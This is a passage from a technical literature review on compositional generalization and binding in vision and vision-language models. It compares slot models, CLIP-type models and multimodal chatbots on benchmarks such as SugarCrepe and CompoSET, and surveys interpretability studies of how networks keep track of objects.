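### Segmentation models as a substitute

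A slot model has to divide an image into objects and describe each one. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that segmentation models, which outline the objects in an image, have largely solved the first task. It compares slot models with two segmentation models, HQES and SAM, on rendered scenes of 11 to 23 objects. On a measure of how well the outlines fit, the best slot model scored 29.9%, HQES 63.8% and SAM 69.7%. However, segmentation models learn from large numbers of example outlines, whereas slot models learn without them.

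Rubinstein and colleagues then built a simple classifier, OCCAM, from existing parts. A segmentation model outlines the objects, and OCCAM cuts out each one and puts it on a gray background. An image model such as CLIP classifies the cut-outs, and OCCAM chooses one as the main object. On Waterbirds, where birds can appear against misleading backgrounds, CLIP correctly classified 83.6% of images in its worst group. OCCAM raised this to 92.1% with outlines from a slot model and 96.0% with outlines from HQES.

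These scores overstate how well a working system would do. To choose the main object, the program picked the cut-out for which CLIP gave the correct label the highest probability, and a system in use wouldn't know the correct label. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge this and present the scores as a test of the outlines. Choosing the main object without the label was harder than finding the objects. When the program instead picked the cut-out on which a group of models made the most confident predictions, accuracy with HQES fell to 86.8% on Waterbirds and to 88.6% on another test, ImageNet-9, where CLIP scored 91.9% on whole images.

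The tests also didn't hold out any combinations, because nobody controlled which animals and backgrounds CLIP saw in training. CounterAnimals compares animals on common backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, with the same animals on rarer ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP was 15.0 points less accurate on the rarer pairings. Removing the backgrounds should have closed this gap if the pairings had caused it, but 8.5 points remained. The photographs of rare pairings were probably harder in other ways, which could also be a problem for other tests of composition on photographs.

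Some later work also treats finding objects and describing them as separate problems. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) takes the object outlines as given during training and pools the patches inside each into a single vector. *Beyond the Encoder* (2026) investigates the object representations that form inside a segmentation model, without building new ones from the model's outlines.

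### Slots on photographs

Two groups have connected slot models to pretrained language models and tested them on questions about photographs. The first group's paper, *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026), compared slot models with dense DINOv2 features. With a seven-billion-parameter language model, the DINOv2 features scored 61.8% on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, and the best slot model scored 58.3%. On questions about whether an object was present, DINOv2 scored 83.3% and the slot model 82.7%. The slot model's scores are impressive because it used seven slots, while DINOv2 used 196 patch vectors.

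The best slot model scored 83.2% on SugarCrepe, below the 88.1% for dense features. In this test, the model has to choose between a correct caption and one with a small change, such as two swapped properties. Of these tests, SugarCrepe comes closest to measuring composition, and slots should help with it if they keep each object's properties together.

In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven slots are too few for a photograph by raising the number to 64 and then 144, which brought little improvement. Across five language models, slots beat dense features in only a few comparisons. The gap was largest on RefCOCO, where the model has to locate an object from a description. DINOv2 scored 59.3% and the best slot model 35.7% with a three-billion-parameter language model, and 69.5% and 41.4% with a seven-billion-parameter one.

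These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Kapl and colleagues. In their synthetic worlds, dense features already gained more than slots from a larger transformer, and a language model is far larger than either transformer they used. The slot models for photographs also had to represent ordinary scenes of all kinds, whereas each slot model in the synthetic study had to represent only one small world. Neither study of photographs held out combinations, so both mainly measure how much useful information the slots keep.

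Dey and colleagues also found that a slot model's regions can be useful even when its slot vectors lose some of that information. They kept the regions that a slot model had found but replaced each slot's vector with the average of the DINOv2 patches in its region. For FT-DINO, a slot model with good outlines, this raised accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of counting and spatial relations, from 55.5% to 58.5%. With averaged patches, FT-DINO's regions also led to better answers than those of a slot model with worse outlines. A model can therefore outline objects well but have poor slot vectors, which helps explain why Singh and colleagues found that skill at outlining objects did little to predict how well a model answered questions.

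Slots can still be the better choice for a small system with a narrow task. Li, Chapin and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube in *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026). The arm succeeded 55.0% of the time with slots and 32.6% with a single DINO vector for the whole scene. A dense grid with 16 times as many vectors as the slot version did no better than the single vector. The test used new random arrangements of the same task, so the results are evidence about efficiency more than composition.

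Dense features don't solve the binding problem either. Dey and colleagues blacked out every part of a photograph that the question didn't mention, and two vision-language models became slightly more accurate. Replacing only the background vectors, after the encoder had processed the whole image, also helped, so at least some of the interference arose in the language model. The evidence is weaker for questions about whether an object is present, because an object detector selected what to black out. If it found no remote control, for example, that result already largely settled whether one was present. Accuracy on CV-Bench, where this is less of a problem, rose by only about one point.

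## Tests of large pretrained vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP use dense image features and have no built-in modules for objects or properties, so their results show how much scale can achieve without explicit structure. But it's hard to tell which combinations are new to them. They train on hundreds of millions or billions of images from the web, and companies usually don't disclose the training data for their newest models. If a model recognizes a cat in a teacup, it may have combined two familiar things, or its training set may have contained hundreds of images of cats in teacups. Most noun-adjective pairs are missing from LAION-400M, but researchers still have to find out which ones.

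Two studies from 2025 dealt with this problem for CLIP, which uses separate encoders to turn each image and each caption into a single vector. In training, CLIP learns to make an image's vector similar to that of its own caption and different from those of the other captions in the same batch. For a new image, it picks the caption with the most similar vector.

### Searching the training data

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) searched the training sets of existing CLIP models for the combinations of objects in two standard test collections, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K. They used a list of 945 nouns for objects. An object counted as present in a training example if the caption mentioned it and an image-tagging program found it in the picture. A test example counted as a new combination if each of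 its objects appeared in training, but never all of them together.

When the task was to find the right image for a caption, 17 to 44% of the test examples were new in this sense, and the share generally fell as training sets grew. The models ranked the right image among their top ten choices about as often for new combinations as for known ones. When the task was to find the caption for an image, 89 to 98% of the examples were new, because photographs contain background objects that captions mention inconsistently. Here the models did slightly worse on new combinations. The results were similar across several architectures and training sets of 3 million to 400 million examples.

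Success depended on how often each object appeared in training. For two objects that appear f₁ and f₂ times, the best predictor of success was the geometric mean, √(f₁f₂). If a training set has a million pictures of dogs and 100 of accordions, the mean is 10,000. Adding 100 pictures of accordions would raise it as much as adding a million pictures of dogs. Rare objects therefore limit success, and Wiedemer and colleagues recommend balancing the objects in a training set instead of only making it larger.

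This is good evidence that CLIP can handle new sets of objects, but the test is fairly easy. A set of three objects counts as new even if training included every pair of those objects. The search also missed objects that captions left out, so some of the "new" combinations probably appeared in training pictures. A model can also find a picture of a dog and an accordion by detecting each object separately, without working out which property belongs to which object. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that binding may not follow the same simple pattern.

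### Training CLIP on known combinations

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, avoided the search by training CLIP models from scratch. Their combinations consisted of an object class and a visual style, such as a sketch of a dog. Every model trained on photographs of all the classes. Some also trained on other styles, such as clipart and paintings, or on sketches of some of the classes. The training sets were of comparable size, so the differences came mainly from the mixture. The table shows accuracy on sketches of the held-out classes:

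| Training data besides photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of some test classes | 19.2% |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, sketches of some test classes | 28.1% |
| Other styles, sketches of classes outside the test | 36.9% |
| Other styles, sketches that include the held-out classes | 44.3% |

Adding other styles helped a great deal, but adding sketches of some test classes made the models slightly worse at recognizing sketches of the others. In the test, the models had to choose among all the classes. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had taken a shortcut by learning that a sketch always shows one of the classes they had seen as sketches. When the researchers replaced those sketches with sketches of classes that weren't possible answers, accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. The replacement may have hidden the shortcut instead of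 removing it, because the models could no longer choose the classes they associated with sketches.

Composition failed almost completely on "quickdraw" images, which are very simple line drawings. The models recognized 50.7% of these drawings when they had seen the class in that style, but only 1.7% when they had not. Removing the name of the style from the captions didn't help.

The study suggests that the variety of training images matters more than their number. Including other styles without enlarging the training set raised performance on sketches by about 11 points, and the main findings were the same with base datasets of about 0.5 million and about 10 million images. But even 10 million images is a small training set for CLIP, so the pattern might change with billions.

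### Swapped captions

Neither study tested binding. In the usual test, a model is given a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere and must choose between the captions "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere". Researchers call the wrong caption a hard negative because it differs little from the right one. A model that treats a caption as an unordered collection of words, or "bag of words", can't tell the two captions apart.

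Winoground, a benchmark from 2022, has 400 sets of two images and two captions, with the same words in both captions. A model passes a set if it gives both correct image-caption pairs higher similarity scores than both incorrect pairs, which random scores would do one time in six. In *Test-Time Matching* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and Tang report that an early CLIP model passed 7.25% of the sets, compared with an estimated 85.5% for people.

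CLIP also fails in much simpler scenes. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP rendered pictures of two objects and, for each picture, a correct caption and a swapped one. CLIP chose the correct caption 56% of the time on CLEVR's simple shapes and 50 to 51% of the time on two sets of animal pictures. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

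### Flaws in the benchmarks

Other early benchmarks used rules to replace, swap or shuffle the words in real captions. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *SugarCrepe* that the resulting captions were often implausible or ungrammatical, such as "The grass is eating the horse." They tested two models that never saw the images, one judging plausibility and the other grammar. On 9 of 10 benchmark tasks, at least one of them beat all 17 CLIP models tested.

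SugarCrepe introduces a benchmark of the same name, with fluent wrong captions written by ChatGPT and checked by hand. Examples were then removed until the two text-only models did no better than chance. Some earlier progress looked much smaller on the new benchmark. A CLIP model trained on hard negatives with replaced words had scored 94.5% on the old kind of replacement test, where people scored 95.3%. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, no CLIP model trained on hard negatives scored above 76.2%, while people scored 99.5%.

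The study also tested four CLIP models that had trained on increasing amounts of data:

| Training examples | Replaced object | Swapped objects | Swapped attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 56.9% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| 128 million | 77.0% | 57.7% | 57.1% |
| 1 billion | 92.7% | 56.1% | 57.7% |
| 13 billion | 95.5% | 65.0% | 66.8% |

With a thousand times as much data, and a larger network at the last step, CLIP became very good at rejecting captions that mentioned the wrong object. On swapped captions, its score rose only about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

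Even the modest gains on swaps may not reflect better vision. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, found textual clues in SugarCrepe that its two filters had missed. Their text-only captioner, trained on captions from the same source as SugarCrepe's correct ones, averaged 82.4% without seeing the images, while CLIP averaged 72.9% and did worse on both kinds of swap. A language model might use the same clues, so the comparison of slots and dense features on SugarCrepe is hard to interpret.

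*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) makes text-only shortcuts useless by scoring the images and captions in both directions, as Winoground does. It also controls the images more tightly than several earlier benchmarks, in which about 97% of pixels differed between the two images in a pair. CompoSET has 1,776 pairs based on 80 realistic generated scenes, and one image in each pair is an edited copy of the other with about 8% of its pixels changed.

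All 22 CLIP-type models scored below the chance level of 16.7%, and the best, a version of SigLIP 2, scored 13.9%. When the edit gave one object a new color, the models passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of the tests. When two objects exchanged colors, 21 of the 22 models passed at most 5.8% of them.

Delisle and Perona interpret the scores on exchanged colors as a systematic preference for the wrong assignment. But a model that preferred the same caption for both images would also score zero, without preferring wrong pairings. They found this kind of bias toward one caption on another benchmark, where CLIP picked the right caption for 92.2% of pictures of one object on another but only 22.3% of pictures of one under another. A very low score therefore shows that a model can't reliably match swapped scenes to their captions, but its vectors may still contain some of the right information.

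### Binding information that CLIP doesn't use

To look for this information, Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers separately on the vectors from CLIP's image and text encoders, which they left unchanged. Each classifier had to name the color or other attribute of one type of object, such as the cube, in a scene with two objects. On scenes whose bindings weren't in the classifiers' training set, accuracy was 95 to 99% with image vectors and 99 to 100% with text vectors.

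Classifiers can reach some of this accuracy without binding information. When the researchers trained encoders only to list the attributes present, similar classifiers still scored 66% with images and 85% with text. CLIP's 96% with CLEVR images is well above the 66%, so its image vectors record which color belongs to which shape. They do so less reliably in crowded scenes, where accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

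The failure therefore seems to come mostly from the comparison between image and text vectors. Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and multiplied the text vectors by a single matrix, trained with swapped captions as hard negatives. Accuracy on new CLEVR scenes rose from 58% to 95%. On SugarCrepe's swaps, a matrix trained on ordinary photographs and captions raised accuracy from 62% to 74%, though better use of textual clues may explain some of the gain. The change slightly reduced accuracy at classifying single objects.

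They suggest that CLIP doesn't learn this alignment because its training doesn't require it. A batch of web captions rarely contains two with the same words in a different order, so a bag of words is usually enough to pick the right caption. Adding more captions of the same kind would do little to change this, which would explain why accuracy on swaps improved so slowly with scale.

Image resolution can also matter. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) proposes a measure of how much binding information a model's vectors contain. Finer input images raised the score from 47.7% to 56.4% on one dataset, but by less than one point on two others.

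### Scoring both pairings together

Changing the scoring can also reveal some of this information. Suppose a model produces these similarities:

| | "Red cube, blue sphere" | "Blue cube, red sphere" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a red cube and a blue sphere | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Picture of a blue cube and a red sphere | 0.27 | 0.33 |

The model fails by Winoground's rule because the first picture is slightly closer to the wrong caption. Zhu and colleagues instead give the model credit whenever the correct pairings have a higher total than the wrong ones, as they do here (0.63 against 0.58). A general preference for one caption or picture adds equally to both totals, so it cancels out.

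On Winoground, the new scoring method raised the score of SigLIP-B16, a model similar to CLIP, from 10.25% to 67%, and that of GPT-4.1, OpenAI's multimodal model from April 2025, from 69.75% to 91.38%, without any change to the models. Much of SigLIP's improvement comes from the test being easier, since random guessing now succeeds one time in two instead of one in six. The new method also relies on knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two pictures, which a person searching a photo library usually wouldn't know.

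Zhu and colleagues present 91.38% as the first result above human performance on Winoground, but the human estimate of 85.5% uses the stricter scoring rule. GPT-4.1 scored almost 16 points below that estimate under the same rule. Their result does support the narrower claim that the old scoring understated both models' ability.

The full method, test-time matching, also retrains the model on the test images and captions. It first treats the model's most confident pairings as correct answers, then gradually includes less confident ones. This raised SigLIP-B16 from 67% to 72.5%. On tests with a single image and several captions, where the new scoring makes no difference, it raised scores by up to 85.7% relative to their starting values. The method doesn't use the correct answers, but it adapts the model to the test set, so its results aren't comparable with those of an unchanged model.

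### Newer multimodal models

Chatbots that accept images can process a picture and a caption together instead of encoding each separately and comparing the vectors, and some of them are much better at binding. On ColorSwap, where the two captions exchange colors, GPT-4.1 scored 91.08% under the strict rule. The best of the CLIP-type models that Delisle and Perona compared on the same benchmark scored 61.0%. GPT-4.1 is several generations old (OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra dates from September 2026), so its score shouldn't be taken as a measure of OpenAI's current models.

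CompoSET is harder. In results from October 2026, on a sample of 200 pairs, the scores were:

| Model | Pairs matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 42.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 12.0% |

With 200 pairs, the first figure is uncertain by about seven points either way. The smaller models' scores are similar to those of the CLIP-type models, but the tests differed. The chatbots made four choices for each pair, and independent guesses would all be right only one time in 16, or about 6%. Their answers also depended on the order of the options. When choosing an image for a caption, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 76.5% of the time if the correct image came first and 30.0% if it came second. Delisle and Perona asked every question in both orders to limit this effect, but some of the errors may still come more from comparing the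 options than from perceiving the images.

Counting is a related test, because a model has to keep similar objects separate. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), also from October, includes two more recent models. The ranges cover several ways of running the test:

| Exact counts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with 2 to 10 objects | 90.0–92.2% | 74.4–82.2% |
| Photographs with 8 to 80 objects | 49–51% | 21–25% |

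On the crowded photographs, Gemini 3.1 Pro was off by three or four objects on average and Claude Sonnet 5 by between five and eight. Counting 80 objects exactly is hard, and a model may miscount because some objects are small or hidden rather than because it fails to combine familiar parts. *HoloCount* (July 2026) found that multimodal models still had trouble counting small objects and ignoring expectations created by a question's wording, and it gives examples of such failures by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

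In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on recognizing the parts of a scene and, separately, on handling those parts in a full caption. A model might first have to choose between "there is a sofa" and "there is a chair", then make the same choice inside a longer description. CLIP correctly recognized 69.5% of the parts by themselves, where guessing gives 50%, and lost only about 2% more in full captions. Four generative open-weight models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma3-12B, recognized the parts much better and generally lost less in full captions.

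Every type of model got worse as captions became more complex, mostly when the captions had more parts of the same type, such as more attributes. Training a version of CLIP on hard negatives raised its SugarCrepe score from 81% to 87%, but its loss in full captions grew to 3.7%, so most of its gain probably came from better recognition. These losses are small partly because Gandhi and colleagues made captions wrong by adding words for things that weren't in the scene. A model could reject such captions without binding, so the test is weak evidence of how models handle swaps.

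None of these tests shows that a frontier model has handled a new combination. CompoSET's images are new, but they show ordinary combinations, such as a blue metal tin. Wiedemer and colleagues' method requires the training data, which is available for CLIP models trained on public collections but not for Claude, Gemini or GPT. The published scores also tend to be for older models than those in use, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better.

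### Composition or wider coverage

For recognizing sets of objects, the gains with scale seem to come both from covering more combinations and from seeing more examples of each object. Larger web collections contain more of the tested combinations, as the falling share of new examples in Wiedemer and colleagues' study shows. But CLIP did not do much worse on the combinations that remained new, so coverage alone doesn't explain the gains. Having more examples of each object helped with known and new combinations alike.

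Kempf and colleagues' results show that the variety of training data can matter even when the amount stays about the same. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports a similar result for image generators. With a fixed number of training images, the generators improved more on new combinations when training covered more combinations than when it repeated the same ones. Researchers who compare a small web collection with a large one change both the amount and the variety of data, so they can't attribute the improvement to either.

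Among CLIP-type models, scale greatly improved object recognition but only slightly improved binding, the assignment of properties to objects. Changing the captions helped binding more. DreamLIP, which trained on detailed descriptions of 30 million images, scored 13.7% on CompoSET, almost the same as the best SigLIP 2 model, which had far more training data. It was also the only one of the 22 models to score above chance when objects exchanged colors, at 18.6%. Detailed captions give more information about which property belongs to which object, so binding may depend on how well the training data covers relations within a scene.

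GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 show that models can bind properties to objects much better than CLIP does without a hand-built module for each object or property. Size may not be the reason, because these models also differ from CLIP in processing images and text together, in their training data and in how they answer. Separating these explanations would require removing a list of color-object pairs from a training set and training models of several sizes on the same remaining data. If larger models did better on the missing pairs, the gain couldn't come from better coverage of those pairs in the data. Only the companies that train the leading commercial models can run that experiment on them.

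## What is found inside networks that succeed or fail

The vision-language models that are good at binding may have formed modules during training. If so, monolithic and modular systems are more alike than they look in architecture diagrams. Outside researchers can't inspect the internals of commercial models, so the evidence comes from smaller networks and open-weight models.

### Information that is present and information that is used

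To probe a network, researchers record its internal activity, leave its weights unchanged, and train a small classifier to read something from that activity, such as the color of a cube in the image. If the classifier works on new images, the activity contains that information in a form a simple classifier can use. The network itself may not use it, as with the binding information in CLIP's image vectors.

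To find out what a network uses, researchers have to intervene by changing something inside it and observing the output. Ablation removes a part of the network, while patching replaces the activity at one point with activity recorded from a different input. Interventions can mislead because they may put a network into a state that never occurs in normal operation, and because almost any serious damage lowers accuracy. They are most convincing when researchers correctly predict the particular wrong answer the network will give.

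### Subnetworks for subtasks

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used ablation to look for modules in ordinary networks. Each problem had four images of two shapes. In three of them, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the network had to pick the image that broke this rule. It could do so by detecting "inside" and "touching" separately, or by storing a single template for the whole rule. The test had four steps:

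1. The researchers trained a network until it was almost always right, then froze its weights.
2. They trained a mask, which keeps some weights and sets the others to zero, so that the remaining subnetwork could detect "inside" whether or not the shapes touched. A penalty kept the subnetwork small.
3. They tested this subnetwork on problems where the odd image broke only the "inside" part of the rule, and on problems where it broke only the "touching" part.
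4. They deleted the subnetwork from the full network and gave the remainder the same two tests.

Like probing, the third step could produce a detector that the full network never used, because choosing weights is a kind of training. The ablation in the fourth step avoids this problem. If deleting the subnetwork greatly reduces accuracy on "inside" but has little effect on "touching", the full network relied on those weights for one subtask and not the other. If it had stored a single template, accuracy on both should fall equally.

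For one of three rules, ResNet-50 had a separable subnetwork for each subtask. For a rule about number and contact, it seemed to handle contact in a compact subnetwork but to spread number over more of its weights. For the third rule, its results didn't differ significantly from those of networks with random weights. Modules appeared more reliably in a small language model, especially after pretraining, but pretraining didn't make them more reliable in vision. The vision transformer never learned the task well enough to test. Every combination of "inside" and "touching" appeared in training, so the study doesn't show whether these modules help with new combinations.

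A module helps with new combinations only if the network can use it in more than one place. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, had already tested this with similar masks. In one experiment, networks received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to produce a + b and c + d. The networks learned addition twice, although one adder would have been enough for both sums. When the researchers deleted the weights that a recurrent network needed for the first sum, its accuracy fell from 100% to 2% on that sum but stayed at 100% on the second. In a simple feedforward network, accuracy after deletion was 20% on the first sum and 94% on the second.

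Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the obstacle to reuse. To use the same adder for two pairs of numbers, a network has to bring both pairs to the same weights in the same format. In a standard network, the weights that move information also transform it, and the networks rarely learned to keep the format constant.

They also trained networks on all combinations of simple commands, such as "jump twice", then kept only the weights needed for a subset of those commands. In one test, the subset included "jump" only by itself, along with other verbs in combinations. The remaining weights were enough for "walk twice", but they often failed on combinations with "jump". Some weights in the full network were therefore specific to particular combinations, much like entries in Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book.

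Both studies are now mostly of historical interest, because their networks were small and transformers route information better. A transformer applies the same weights to every patch of an image, so it doesn't have to relearn an operation for each location. Its attention layers also determine which patches exchange information.

### Attention heads as a reusable code

An attention layer has several heads. For any two tokens, q and k, each head computes a score for how much q should take from k, and uses its own matrix to transform what it passes on. With H heads, the information that passes from k to q is

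(a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + … + a_H W_H) x_k,

where x_k is the vector for k, the a's are the scores and the W's are the matrices. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, point out that this is a hypernetwork. The matrices are its modules, and the list of scores is a short code that specifies how to mix them. Redhardt and colleagues' hyperteacher built its tasks in the same way. Because the layer uses the same matrices for every pair of tokens, an operation that it learns for one pair is available for all the others, which is what the double-addition networks lacked.

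This formula is true of every transformer, including those that fail on new combinations. Whether a trained transformer reuses particular codes for particular operations has to be tested experimentally. Schug and colleagues did this with a symbolic version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the missing panel in a three-by-three grid. Each panel had four numbers instead of a drawing. Each number followed one of eight rules along the rows, such as addition or a steady progression, and the transformer had to predict all four numbers in the last panel. The researchers also shuffled the order of the numbers from column to column, so the transformer had to work out which ones belonged together. Training left out 25% of the possible rule combinations.

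Accuracy on the held-out combinations rose as the researchers increased the training set from 10 to 40 million problems and made the transformers wider or deeper, reaching 80% with enough data and size. The extra problems used the same rule combinations as before, so more examples helped without more coverage. More examples alone had not helped in Uselis and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason for the difference is that coverage was already 75% here, and the extra examples mainly helped the transformers learn the individual rules.

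The codes in the last layer formed clusters that closely matched the rules. A classifier trained on codes from familiar rule combinations could also identify the rules in held-out combinations. Addition and subtraction had very similar codes, so the transformers may have used nearly the same operation for both.

These findings all come from probing, while the evidence that the codes matter comes from changing the network's design. Transformers with one head, which can only make a single operation stronger or weaker, did noticeably worse on held-out combinations. A version called HYLA, which adds a nonlinear step to each operation and rescales the scores across heads, did better than standard attention, especially when the transformers were small or had fewer training problems. But these were different networks trained from scratch, and the changes may have affected them in other ways. A more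 direct test would be to swap the code inside a trained transformer and check whether it then applied a different rule.

Earlier studies, which Schug and colleagues discuss, also provide some evidence against the idea. They found that removing almost all the heads from some layers of trained transformers caused little loss in performance, so the mixture of operations can't matter much in those layers.

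### How vision-language models keep track of objects

The Raven's experiment used numbers, so it left out perception. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied pictures, using an open-weight vision-language model called Qwen2-VL. They gave it an image of colored shapes and an unfinished caption, such as "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a", which it had to complete with the missing object. An expanded version of the paper, by Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), describes three groups of attention heads:

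1. At the words "red square", heads in layers 12 to 16 retrieve the location of the red square in the image.
2. At the last word of the caption, heads in layers 18 and 19 select the location of an object that the caption hasn't mentioned.
3. Heads in layers 20 to 27 use this location to retrieve the object's color and shape from the image patches.

The researchers call the location code a position ID. It works like a pointer in a computer program, because it identifies an object without describing it. Probing supports this account. At layer 19, the model's activity at the last word depended clearly on the missing object's position but not on its color or shape. By layer 27, the activity depended clearly on color and shape but not on position.

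Patching gives stronger evidence that the second group of heads carries the missing object's location. Suppose the image has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption mentions only the red square. The researchers ran the model on a second image with the two objects swapped, and copied the output of these heads into the first run. The missing object is the blue circle in both images, so copying would change nothing if the heads carried its color and shape. If they carried its location, they would point to the left, and the model would name the red square again. Patching pushed the model toward naming the red square.

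In another experiment, the researchers swapped the location codes of two objects by adding the average difference between their positions to the vectors that attention uses to find patches. When asked for one object's color, the model then tended to give the other's. The swap was 93 to 99% effective in the layers that retrieve features and much less effective in earlier layers.

These experiments also help explain binding errors. Qwen2-VL made more mistakes when objects shared colors and shapes, and its position codes were weaker in those scenes. The researchers replaced the weak codes with average codes from scenes where the objects were more distinct:

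| Scene | Distinct objects | Objects that share features | Shared features, codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 objects | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 objects | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement restored about half of the lost accuracy, so poor location codes cause a good part of these errors. It isn't a practical remedy, because the researchers had to know where the missing object was to choose the right replacement. The other half of the loss is still unexplained, and *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanisms behind errors with several objects as "poorly understood".

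The 2026 version found the same three groups of heads in seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families. An independent blog post, *Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"*, reproduced most but not all of the results. Related mechanisms may be common. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that language models convert words into abstract variables, operate on those variables, and convert them back into words. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a vision transformer that also receives the question binds and locates objects in three stages.

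This is the best evidence that a network without built-in modules can develop something that works like them. The model reuses an operation, since the same heads can retrieve the features of a red square or a purple star. These heads also do part of what slots do, but with dense features. However, colored shapes are common on the web, and nobody held any out of these models' training, so the experiments show a mechanism that could handle new combinations, but not that it does. The study of Raven's matrices did hold out combinations, but it relied mostly on probing. The obvious next experiment is to find such heads in a network that succeeds on held-out combinations and then disable them.

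### Separated factors that don't stay separate

A disentangled representation stores each factor of a scene as a separate number, so changing an object's color changes only one number. We might expect a network with such a representation to handle new combinations of factors easily. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, trained encoders and decoders on a task that strongly encourages such representations. The network received two images and had to redraw the first with one property taken from the second. For familiar combinations, the best networks separated the factors almost perfectly.

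The training data left out squares on the right side of the image in dSprites, pills in half of the colors in Shapes3D, and cylinders at half of the heights in MPI3D. The networks drew these combinations badly. They usually got the position or color right but the shape wrong, for example by drawing an ellipse instead of a square.

Montero and colleagues examined the representations and found that the encoder had put the new images in the wrong place, often on top of familiar combinations, though the shift was smaller on MPI3D. The decoder was therefore not simply misreading a correct representation. A representation can look disentangled on the training combinations and still fail to separate the same factors in new ones. This may be why, as Camposampiero and colleagues note, some studies find that disentanglement helps with generalization and others find no clear connection.

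Decoders can fail too, even when their input is already disentangled. In *Compositional Generalization Requires More Than Disentangled Representations*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave a convolutional network two coordinates, x and y, as separate inputs and trained it to draw a blurred spot, or "bump", at that position. Training left out every position in a central region, although each x and each y from that region appeared in other pairs.

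When asked for a bump in the center, the network often produced several bumps in the wrong places. Liang and colleagues found that its output was roughly an overlay of training images with the same x and training images with the same y. The network had processed the two coordinates separately, but used them only to retrieve memorized images.

They then traced where the separation was lost. At each layer, they measured how the network's activity changed when x moved slightly and when y moved slightly. If g_xx and g_yy are the squared sizes of the two changes and g_xy measures their overlap, the score is

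1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|).

The score is 1 when the two changes are independent and 0.5 when they are identical. Both the score and the accuracy of a linear probe for x and y declined from layer to layer. The task doesn't require a lower score. Moving a round bump sideways and moving it upward change the picture in independent ways, so a correct drawing would also score 1, apart from edge effects. Some of Redhardt and colleagues' perceptrons lost their list of modules in a similar way.

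Two remedies worked, and both separate the factors in the image as well as in the input. Multiplying a vertical stripe at x by a horizontal stripe at y produces a bump at (x, y). In the first remedy, the network turns each coordinate into its own image-sized map and then combines the maps, and penalties during training push these maps toward simple stripes. With the penalties, the network did much better in the center but had slightly higher error on familiar positions.

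The second remedy changes only the training data. The researchers added pictures of single stripes, one for each x and one for each y. A network trained on stripes alone drew two crossing stripes at positions in the center. When the training set also included some bumps from outside the center, the network drew proper bumps in the center. The number of images needed for 90% accuracy grew with the cube of the image's width for bumps alone, but only in proportion to the width for stripes. This comparison somewhat favors the stripes, because accuracy depended only on the location of the darkest pixel, so two crossing stripes could count as correct without forming a bump. The published version has a new title that refers to the remedy, *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*.

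The bump task may exaggerate how badly decoders handle new combinations. With only bumps in training, the middle of the picture was almost always blank, so the network had to both combine familiar coordinates and draw where it had hardly ever drawn anything. Wiedemer and colleagues' sprite models had a similar weakness when part of a sprite stayed hidden in training. The stripes run through the middle, so some of their benefit may come from showing the network how to draw there, rather than from showing it each factor alone.

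## Systems built from several models, and evidence from use

An engineer can build a modular system by connecting several trained models instead of dividing one network into modules. An object detector, a depth estimator and a language model can form such a system even if each is monolithic. The engineer doesn't have to train the parts together, which avoids the difficulty networks have in learning a modular structure on their own. Each task still needs a module layout, which language models can now write.

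### Programs that call vision models

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) presented VisProg, a system in which the language model GPT-3 writes a program for each new instruction without access to the image. GPT-3's prompt contains a few example instructions paired with handwritten programs, followed by the new instruction. Each line of the program it writes calls one of 20 modules, which include detectors, a question-answering model and simple operations such as cropping. Unlike neural module networks, VisProg doesn't have to learn its modules.

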